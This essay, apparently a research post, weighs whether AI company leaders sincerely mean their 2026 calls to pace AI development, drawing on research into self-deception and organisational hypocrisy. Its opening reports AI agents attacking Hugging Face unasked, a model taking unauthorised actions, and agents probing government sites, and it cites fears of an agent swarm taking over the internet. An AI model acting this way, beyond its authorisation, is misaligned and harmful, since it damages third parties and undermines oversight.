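In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and OpenAI temporarily halted development of its models. Anthropic also paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios'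 *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Both companies were responding to failures that had already happened, so even leaders who only pretended to believe in their mission might have paused to repair the damage.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry on 12 September to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons for acting now. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

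His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, meaning outside specialists with ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. The second step could begin before China agreed to anything, so its condition was easier to meet than the one in the June essay. Someone who was only pretending would have had no reason to make the condition easier, so the change is mild evidence of sincerity.

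Amodei also explained why he had not favoured a slowdown in 2023. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, so they could not have used the extra time well. That argument is reasonable, but it seems to conflict with his account of holding back the first Claude in 2022, when he thought a few extra months were worth a great deal of money. The two are compatible if he thought delaying the start of a race was useful but interrupting it a year later was not.

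Sam Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted endorsements of a slower pace from the four biggest AI laboratories within nine hours. These replies did not meet the condition that rivals slow down verifiably, because a social media post can't verify what a company is training. But they made it harder for any of the companies to claim that the others would never consider slowing down.

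Musk had supported a slowdown before. In March 2023 he signed a Future of Life Institute open letter calling on all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and launched it publicly that July. xAI had no model close to GPT-4, so the pause would have hardly restricted it and would have given it time to catch up. Someone who sincerely wanted a pause might also have joined the race after rivals refused to stop, but Musk founded xAI before he knew how they would respond. His signature is therefore very weak evidence that he wanted restraint, although he had warned about the dangers of AI for years.

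Google DeepMind has been less prominent in these exchanges. Its chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, signed the July petition, as did Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Another signatory, the Google researcher Stephanie Chan, named DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as one of the leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down. Someone who didn't mean these statements could easily make them too. Opening DeepMind's training to embedded evaluators would be much better evidence.

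### What the companies did next

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, for the second time in three months. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quoted its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI expected to pause again when new problems emerged. The pause probably set OpenAI back somewhat, but it came just after an embarrassing disclosure and while lawmakers were pressing for a slowdown. The pause is therefore better evidence that OpenAI responds to incidents than that it would slow down as part of an agreement.

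Anthropic meanwhile began admitting evaluators to check whether it follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it would use several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would also monitor figures such as how much research AI performs and how Anthropic divides its computing power. Someone who planned to promise a slowdown and secretly keep racing would not want evaluators to have this access.

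The evaluators' usefulness depends on what they can publish. A separate review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the problem. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it could state its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. A company that wanted a slower race would worry about that, but so would one guarding trade secrets. METR could at least reveal that the redactions affected its findings, but outsiders can't check the redacted evidence and have to trust METR's judgement.

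Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that the company could improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

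Amodei also proposed that American law impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lotz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. This resembles the first half of Howard's suggestion, but for two weeks at a time, which is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone.

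Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up almost half its lead. But Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. He expected the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, to postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

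A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the pause was a real delay, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators could check this by comparing Anthropic's chip use with training plans written before the decision.

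Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may explain the rise, but the rise is no evidence that the delay was a heavy commercial sacrifice. Anthropic had already told investors in its S-1 that wider pacing would need the whole industry, so they had little reason to fear that the company would stop alone. The S-1 statement is also consistent with what Amodei told the public.

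The delay is moderate evidence of sincerity. Anthropic acted before rivals had agreed to anything, and no scandal forced it to. But the measured effect is small, and Anthropic may have wanted to look responsible if it expected tougher laws from the next Congress.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's answer

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, arguing that people could keep control of the future only if developers limited how capable superintelligence became relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier laboratory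 should be willing to make the same commitment.

OpenAI had already suggested in *Governance of superintelligence*, from May 2023, that developers might collectively limit how much frontier AI improved each year. In November 2026, Pachocki added a way to measure that improvement, suggesting that companies use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

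During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. If that probability improves to 1 in 10, its perplexity falls to 10. Companies could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

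Anthropic replied on 4 December with Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's loss curve, as Pachocki had done for OpenAI, and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss alone could therefore push companies to put more effort into that stage, which would keep making their models more dangerous without changing the measured loss.

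This exchange is the best sign so far that the two companies want an agreement. Each gave its rival information that AI companies rarely share, and they argued about a specific measure. Companies that only pretended to want an agreement could have kept exchanging general statements. But they could also argue about measures for years, so the evidence will weaken if no limit follows.

The form of a limit also affects which companies it disadvantages. A common ceiling hurts the leading company most, because its rivals can catch up while it waits, whereas an equal waiting period for everyone largely preserves its lead. Anthropic was ahead in the autumn of 2026, so it had a commercial reason to prefer a waiting period, and OpenAI had one to prefer a ceiling. In his second essay, Amodei partly went against Anthropic's commercial interest by also asking the government to block models that passed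 capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a rule would probably stop Anthropic first.

| Company | What it has done | What it asks of others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Begun admitting evaluators, delayed pretraining, paused some releases, promised a 14-day wait, published its loss curve | Laws on testing, evaluators and waiting periods, and coordinated pacing |
| OpenAI | Paused training twice after incidents, cancelled one model, published its loss curve | Common limits, and a commitment never to build superintelligence that takes control from people |
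| Google DeepMind | Senior staff signed the July petition | US support for an international effort on pacing tools |

### Antitrust law

The companies have one good excuse for not agreeing to slow down together. Competitors who agree to restrict what they sell can break American antitrust law even if they are trying to protect the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe work. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay better models, a court might view the agreement as two rivals withholding improved products from customers. In his first essay, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support.

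Government support for a pause is uncertain. In September, President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes". A leader who only pretends to believe in the mission could therefore endorse a government-backed pause without much risk of having to take part in one.

Antitrust law still allows companies to jointly ask Congress for new rules, and each company may decide independently to slow down, publish its own limits or admit inspectors. Pachocki's proposal relies on this, because each company would adopt the common limits individually. The companies would still have to be careful, since a court can infer an illegal agreement from private assurances. So the law explains why there is no joint pause, but not why any company would refuse to take steps of its own.

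### Who benefits from a slowdown

Some critics think the leading companies want rules that would protect their position, which economists call regulatory capture. David Sacks has said that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", meaning a government licensing office where developers would have to queue. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei answered that the rules Anthropic had supported either exempted companies that spent little on training or applied only to the most advanced models. He also said he wanted to allow models that anyone can download, while dealing with their particular risks.

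The exemptions protect small companies, but they don't fully answer the objection, because a slowdown at the frontier could still preserve the ranking of the largest companies. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote this. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but he objected to letting the industry police itself. He thought people should take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

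Amodei's positions on liability and state law are harder to explain as regulatory capture. A company that wanted new rules to protect it would ask Congress to shield companies that comply from lawsuits and to override stricter state laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei opposing such a shield and arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Both positions would disadvantage Anthropic if Congress followed his advice, but so far they are only recommendations.

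### The case for stopping sooner

Lifland, who works at Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, thinks Amodei asks for too little. In his view, making the risks very small would require slowing down for many years, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

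He therefore wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the US is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to reach a deal. Development would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. In the payoff table, this means accepting the outcome worth 1 for a while to persuade the rival to move to the outcome worth 4.

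Amodei had already argued that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks a pause would delay great benefits. He and Lifland could both be sincere, since they disagree about how long alignment will take and how China would respond. For example, Amodei could sincerely reject Lifland's plan if he thought China would use the pause to catch up.

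Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. If he is right, Amodei's proposal would be useful but far too small for the danger Amodei describes. Mowshowitz suspects the proposal falls short because Amodei has to believe careful work can make AI safe, since nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the field to improve it. Amodei's optimism would then be motivated, though it could still be correct.

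### When Anthropic says it would stop

In the second essay, Amodei made one commitment that does not depend on rivals. He wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this is the strongest promise he has made since Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It is also very hard to test, because the trigger is a change in what he or his colleagues believe.

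It is unclear what could change the leaders' minds. Evan Hubinger has said that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, but that does not prove that nobody will find one. Each failed method could equally mean that researchers need more time. Amodei puts the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10% to 25%, so "safely" evidently does not require him to think disaster very unlikely on the present course.

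The promise also conflicts with the race argument. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic by supposing that AI had about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic built it quickly, and 60% if someone else did. On those odds, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But the same reasoning would justify continuing even if Amodei came to think the chances were 20% with Anthropic in the race and 10% without it, and almost nobody would call a 20% chance of success safe. His promise to stop matters only if he would keep it in such a case, despite the race argument.

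Anthropic could make the promise testable by deciding now what evidence would lead it to stop. For example, it might say that it would stop if three successive generations of models deceived outside evaluators despite the best available training. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust could judge whether this had happened.

A smaller version of this test is due in January 2027. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. If Anthropic publishes its standard beforehand and lets the evaluators report whether it met that standard, outsiders will be able to see whether a bad result can make the company delay training. If it just announces that it is satisfied and starts training, outsiders will have only its word that it made enough progress.

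## Explanations other than belief or pretence

If Anthropic resumes pretraining in January 2027 and announces that its safety work has gone well enough, its leaders could be right, lying, or honestly mistaken because they were less critical of evidence they wanted to believe. A company's actions can also differ from its words without anyone in it being dishonest, since the people who write its policies are often not the people who carry them out. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have studied how such mistakes and mismatches happen, mostly outside the AI industry.

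### How people come to believe their own case

In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argued that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Conscious liars can give themselves away, and keeping up a lie takes mental effort. People who believe the false story avoid both problems, and others may punish them less if the truth comes out. Overrating oneself also makes a person seem more confident, which has social advantages.

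When they made this argument, most of the evidence showed only that people fool themselves, not that this helps them fool others. In a later experiment, von Hippel and colleagues paid people to present a man called Mark as either good or bad. Von Hippel told Scientific American, in *Living a Lie*, that participants processed the information about Mark in a biased way, convinced themselves and then convinced others.

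The best test outside the laboratory comes from debating tournaments, where organisers assign each speaker a side at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments. After 15 minutes of preparation, just before speaking, the debaters estimated how likely certain factual claims were to be true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one claim was that over 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area did the UK more harm than good. Accurate estimates improved the debaters' chance of winning a cash prize, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

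Before the debate, debaters were 7 percentage points more likely than their opponents to believe claims that helped their own side. An hour of hearing the opposing arguments reduced the gap only to about 5 points. They also began about 6 points more confident that their side of the motion would win in other rooms, and the debate increased this gap to about 8. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about facts but just as biased about the strength of their side. Debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side scored higher, which fits von Hippel and Trivers' theory.

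These effects are real but small. The two sides moved about equally far from the neutral judges' estimates, so a debater who would otherwise have thought a claim 50% likely might have put it at 53% or 54%. That is enough to tip someone who was undecided, but not to turn a sceptic into a believer. Leaders of AI companies have argued their case for years, with fortunes at stake, so their beliefs may have shifted much further, but nobody has measured this. They also chose their side, many perhaps because they already believed in it.

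### A lawsuit over a motorcycle accident

Bargaining experiments show how self-interest affects the way people interpret evidence. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) paired up 98 business students as the two sides in a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Both students in each pair read the same 27 pages about the case. Each guessed how much a real judge had awarded, with a reward for getting close, and then the pair had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. The results affected the students' grades.

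Before negotiating, half the pairs also had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs who listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs who failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The ordinary pairs read the same pages and sincerely reached different conclusions. They were not just posturing, because an inflated guess reduced their chance of the reward. In earlier work by the same researchers, telling people about the bias had no effect. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

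Anthropic's admission in 2023 that its work on AI might have biased its forecasts is therefore not very reassuring. A specific list of weaknesses in its argument would be more reassuring. Amodei came closer to this in his message to staff about Gulf investment, where he set out the main objections to his decision.

There are reasons for caution about the bargaining results. The instructions for listing weaknesses also told students which way people usually err, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. In a companion experiment, described by Autor (2006) in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, some people learned which side they were on before reading the case and others only afterwards. When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated it for *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, people who knew their role first again settled less often. But the effect was much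 smaller than in the original, and one statistical analysis favoured there being no effect.

Real negotiators may have a similar bias. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that found self-serving judgments of fairness. But Autor notes that negotiators' answers to such a survey may be strategic. A union official who names only well-paid districts as fair comparisons may believe they are fair, or may already be bargaining. Statements by AI executives have the same problem, since nobody pays the executives to answer accurately.

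The companion experiment suggests that it is useful to ask whether a leader held a belief before having an interest in holding it. Altman wrote that superhuman AI might wipe out humanity before he co-founded OpenAI, so owning or running an AI company can't explain why he thought so. But the justification he later needed was a different belief, that OpenAI should build superhuman AI. People usually adopt that second belief at about the time they start or join a company that depends on it.

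Self-interest can distort an honest belief, and so can talking mostly to people who share it. Sarah Kreps, the Cornell professor who granted that people in Silicon Valley are sincere, also told ABC News that they live in "echo chambers". People in that position can become surer of their view even if they have nothing to gain. If that has happened at an AI company, a hundred employees who sincerely agree with the chief executive may be much weaker evidence that the chief executive is right than a hundred independent judgements would be.

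### Organisations that say one thing and do another

In 1977 the sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal policies and departments because society expects them to, not because the policies help them do their work. Meeting these expectations makes an organisation look responsible and helps it attract money and support. For example, a company may put up No Smoking signs and create a safety department to avoid accusations of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces the rules.

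The structure an organisation is expected to have may get in the way of its actual work, so organisations separate the two. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Managers avoid inspecting the work too closely, because they might find that practice doesn't match policy. Instead, everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. This is easiest where results are hard to judge, as in schools, where few people can tell whether pupils have been taught well.

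AI safety is also hard to judge from outside, so it is a likely place for decoupling. OpenAI's Superalignment pledge fits the pattern, because two research leaders announced it while other managers controlled the chips. Decoupling could explain how the shortfall arose without anyone planning to deceive the public. It explains less well why managers kept refusing the team's requests after the researchers complained.

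Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, went further and argued that hypocrisy can be useful to an organisation. When groups it depends on want incompatible things, it can satisfy one with talk, another with formal decisions and a third with action. Brunsson studied Swedish local governments, including a city that had money for only one of the large projects voters wanted but supported many in less than a year. Before an election, its politicians ranked 44 projects, put a new school at the top and campaigned on it. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians ranked the school next to last. The following month they budgeted for four other projects, and in the end they built only a new town hall.

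This can happen without anyone being personally inconsistent. Each group can argue honestly for what it wants, and the budget is a compromise that may not last the year. An AI company could also have a policy team that sincerely wants strict rules, a sales team that sincerely wants fast releases and a finance team that sincerely wants more chips.

Brunsson's theory also implies that talk can substitute for action. He observed that governments often find it easier to carry out their opponents' policies than their own, because their stated ideals reassure the supporters who might object. Sweden's most extensive nationalisation of industry came under a liberal government, after 44 years of socialist rule. By the same logic, an AI company with a strong reputation for caution may find it easier to race, because the people most likely to protest trust it. Observers would then be wrong to treat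 every safety statement as a small sign of restraint.

But this theory is a weaker excuse for leaders than for organisations. A company has a chief executive who can overrule its departments, unlike a city council, whose parties answer to different voters. If the chief executive knows that the company isn't doing what it promised and keeps repeating the promise, the organisation's structure no longer fully explains the contradiction. Altman may have done this when he repeated the 20% figure in August 2024.

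### When talk comes before action

In a 2013 article on corporate social responsibility, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued that announcing ideals a company does not yet live up to can help it improve. They call this aspirational talk. Staff may start to measure their own work against the ideals, and outsiders can quote them back to the company. If companies could describe only what they had already achieved, they would be under less pressure to do better.

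Their later paper, *Talk-action dynamics* (2019), concerns aspirations that take considerable effort and an unpredictable amount of time to carry out. It distinguishes four kinds of talk, used to explore, formulate, implement and evaluate an aspiration. A gap between talk and action that is normal while a company is exploring an idea would be much more worrying when it is evaluating the results. *Timely hypocrisy* examines how organisations respond when critics call them hypocrites, since the accusation can itself change what happens next.

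Some AI companies' promises may have changed their conduct even if some of the people who made them had doubts. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy led staff to build better filters against misuse. OpenAI's Charter gave critics and two attorneys general a standard to hold the company to during its restructuring.

Brunsson's theory treats talk as a substitute for action, so it predicts that the gap between them will persist for as long as the talk keeps supporters satisfied. The theory of aspirational talk predicts that conduct will move towards the talk, especially after criticism. But a company can also close the gap by lowering the promise, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause, so an observer has to check whether the company changed its conduct or its words.

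Aspirational talk is also an easy excuse, because a company can describe any broken promise as an ambition that needs more time. The excuse is more believable if the company called the promise an ambition at the outset and said when it expected to achieve it. The excuse is weak if someone relied on the promise immediately, such as a researcher who joined OpenAI for the promised computing power.

### The Business Roundtable statement

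Mission statements by ordinary companies are a useful comparison. Since 1997 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, had said that companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders. In August 2019 it published a new statement on the purpose of a corporation, in which 181 chief executives committed to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well.

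In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked who had approved each company's decision to sign the Business Roundtable's 2019 commitment to serve all stakeholders. Of the 48 companies that answered, only one said its board of directors had. Boards normally approve major changes of direction, so it seems that most of these chief executives did not think they were making one.

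In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita examined the governance documents of more than 100 public companies that had joined the statement. Most still had guidelines that put shareholders first. When shareholders submitted proposals asking how the companies would carry out the statement, most replied that signing it required no changes, and none accepted that it did. The great majority did not mention the statement in the documents they sent shareholders before their next annual meetings. Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the commitment was largely for show.

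Yet the chief executives may not have been lying. Many probably believed that their companies already treated workers and customers well and that this was good for shareholders in the long run, so they could sign honestly without seeing any reason to consult the board. But a statement that changes nothing gives the public little to rely on, even if the signatories meant it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further than most of these companies by writing a public purpose into their legal form. The comparison is a reason to check less visible documents too, such as bonus plans, board minutes and the criteria for promoting managers. If a company's leaders say safety comes first but pay managers only for growth, they may still believe what they say, but they haven't organised the company around it.

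### Looking for lies in the way executives speak

In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (2012), David Larcker and Anastasia Zakolyukina tested whether a leader's choice of words can reveal insincerity. They studied calls in which executives answer analysts' questions about quarterly results, and labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to make a serious correction to the accounts it had discussed. They then trained statistical models to tell deceptive calls from truthful ones by the kinds of words the executives used.

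The models did 6% to 16% better than random guessing on calls outside their training data. Deceptive executives referred more often to what everyone supposedly knows, used fewer mildly positive words and mentioned shareholder value less.

That was at least as good as models based on the accounts themselves, but far too weak for judging an individual. Suppose a similar model flagged 58% of deceptive speakers and 42% of truthful ones. A flag would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, so an observer who started at even odds would become only 58% confident that the speaker was being deceptive. The flag would be about as informative as the safety pledge announcement in the earlier example.

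The method would probably work even less well on mission claims. Larcker and Zakolyukina could check their labels against corrected accounts, but there is no similar record of whether chief executives believed in their missions. Without known cases of sincere and insincere mission claims, nobody can train the model or measure its errors. The verbal clues would also mean something different. An executive who doesn't mention shareholder value on an earnings call may be avoiding the subject, but there is little reason to mention it in an essay about humanity's future. Executives also prepare essays and speeches far more than answers to unexpected questions.

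Self-deception is also hard to detect. If von Hippel and Trivers are right, people who have convinced themselves of a belief that serves their interests show fewer signs of lying because they are not consciously lying, so even a perfect lie detector would classify them as honest.

### Telling motivated belief from pretence

Better evidence comes from what leaders do with information in private. The table shows what an observer might expect from a leader whose belief is well founded, one whose belief is motivated, and one who is pretending.

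| Observation | Well-founded belief | Motivated belief | Pretence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private papers | Same case as in public, with serious doubts discussed | Same case, with doubts explained away | Case missing, or discussed as a sales pitch |
| Treatment of evidence | Same standard for welcome and unwelcome results | Unwelcome results checked much harder | Accurate private assessment, slanted public one |
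| Conditions for changing course | Specific, and followed when met | Avoided, or reinterpreted when met | Vague, or dropped when costly |

Private papers are the best way to separate motivated belief from pretence, because a pretender can drop the public story in a diary and a motivated believer has no reason to. But they rarely give a clear answer. In OpenAI's private papers, the same founders wrote sincerely about the danger of AGI and admitted that money had distracted them from it. A careful pretender may also write nothing down.

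People can reach a false conclusion through how they treat evidence, without falsifying any of it. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each safety test has a 20% chance of missing the danger. A company that runs one test and accepts the result has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing the model. Now suppose its staff accept any reassuring result at once but repeat an alarming test up to twice, in case something went wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, yet the staff could sincerely say that they had taken extra care.

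The pressure that Holden Karnofsky described among Anthropic's staff could lead to this, though he did not think their decisions had been unreasonable. Outsiders could check by comparing how often the company repeated tests with good results and tests with bad ones. If leaders were pretending, their private risk estimates and emergency plans would reflect the alarming results, but their public statements would not.

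Leaders' advance statements of what would change their minds are a good test of whether their beliefs respond to evidence, but a poor way to tell motivated belief from pretence, because a leader in either case can find a reason why the condition does not apply. Anthropic's leaders, for example, might have expected all along to abandon their 2023 rule against using dangerous rivals as an excuse, or they might have sincerely found the argument for keeping it less convincing as the sacrifice it required came closer.

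A leader can also move from one category to another over time. If debaters can shift their beliefs in 15 minutes, a leader who begins with a sales pitch may come to believe it after giving it for several years. Evidence that someone was pretending in 2019 therefore doesn't show that they are pretending in 2026. A leader who was sincere at first can also end up repeating the justification out of habit.

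Kreps told ABC News that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She wondered whether American companies would reconsider their models' safeguards as they compete with Chinese models that have fewer restrictions. If that happens, a pretender would remove a safeguard knowing it mattered, while a motivated believer would first become convinced that it had never mattered much. Because the released model would be the same, a researcher could tell the two leaders apart only from private records from the weeks before the decision, and even those would not help if the believer had changed his or her mind before writing anything down.
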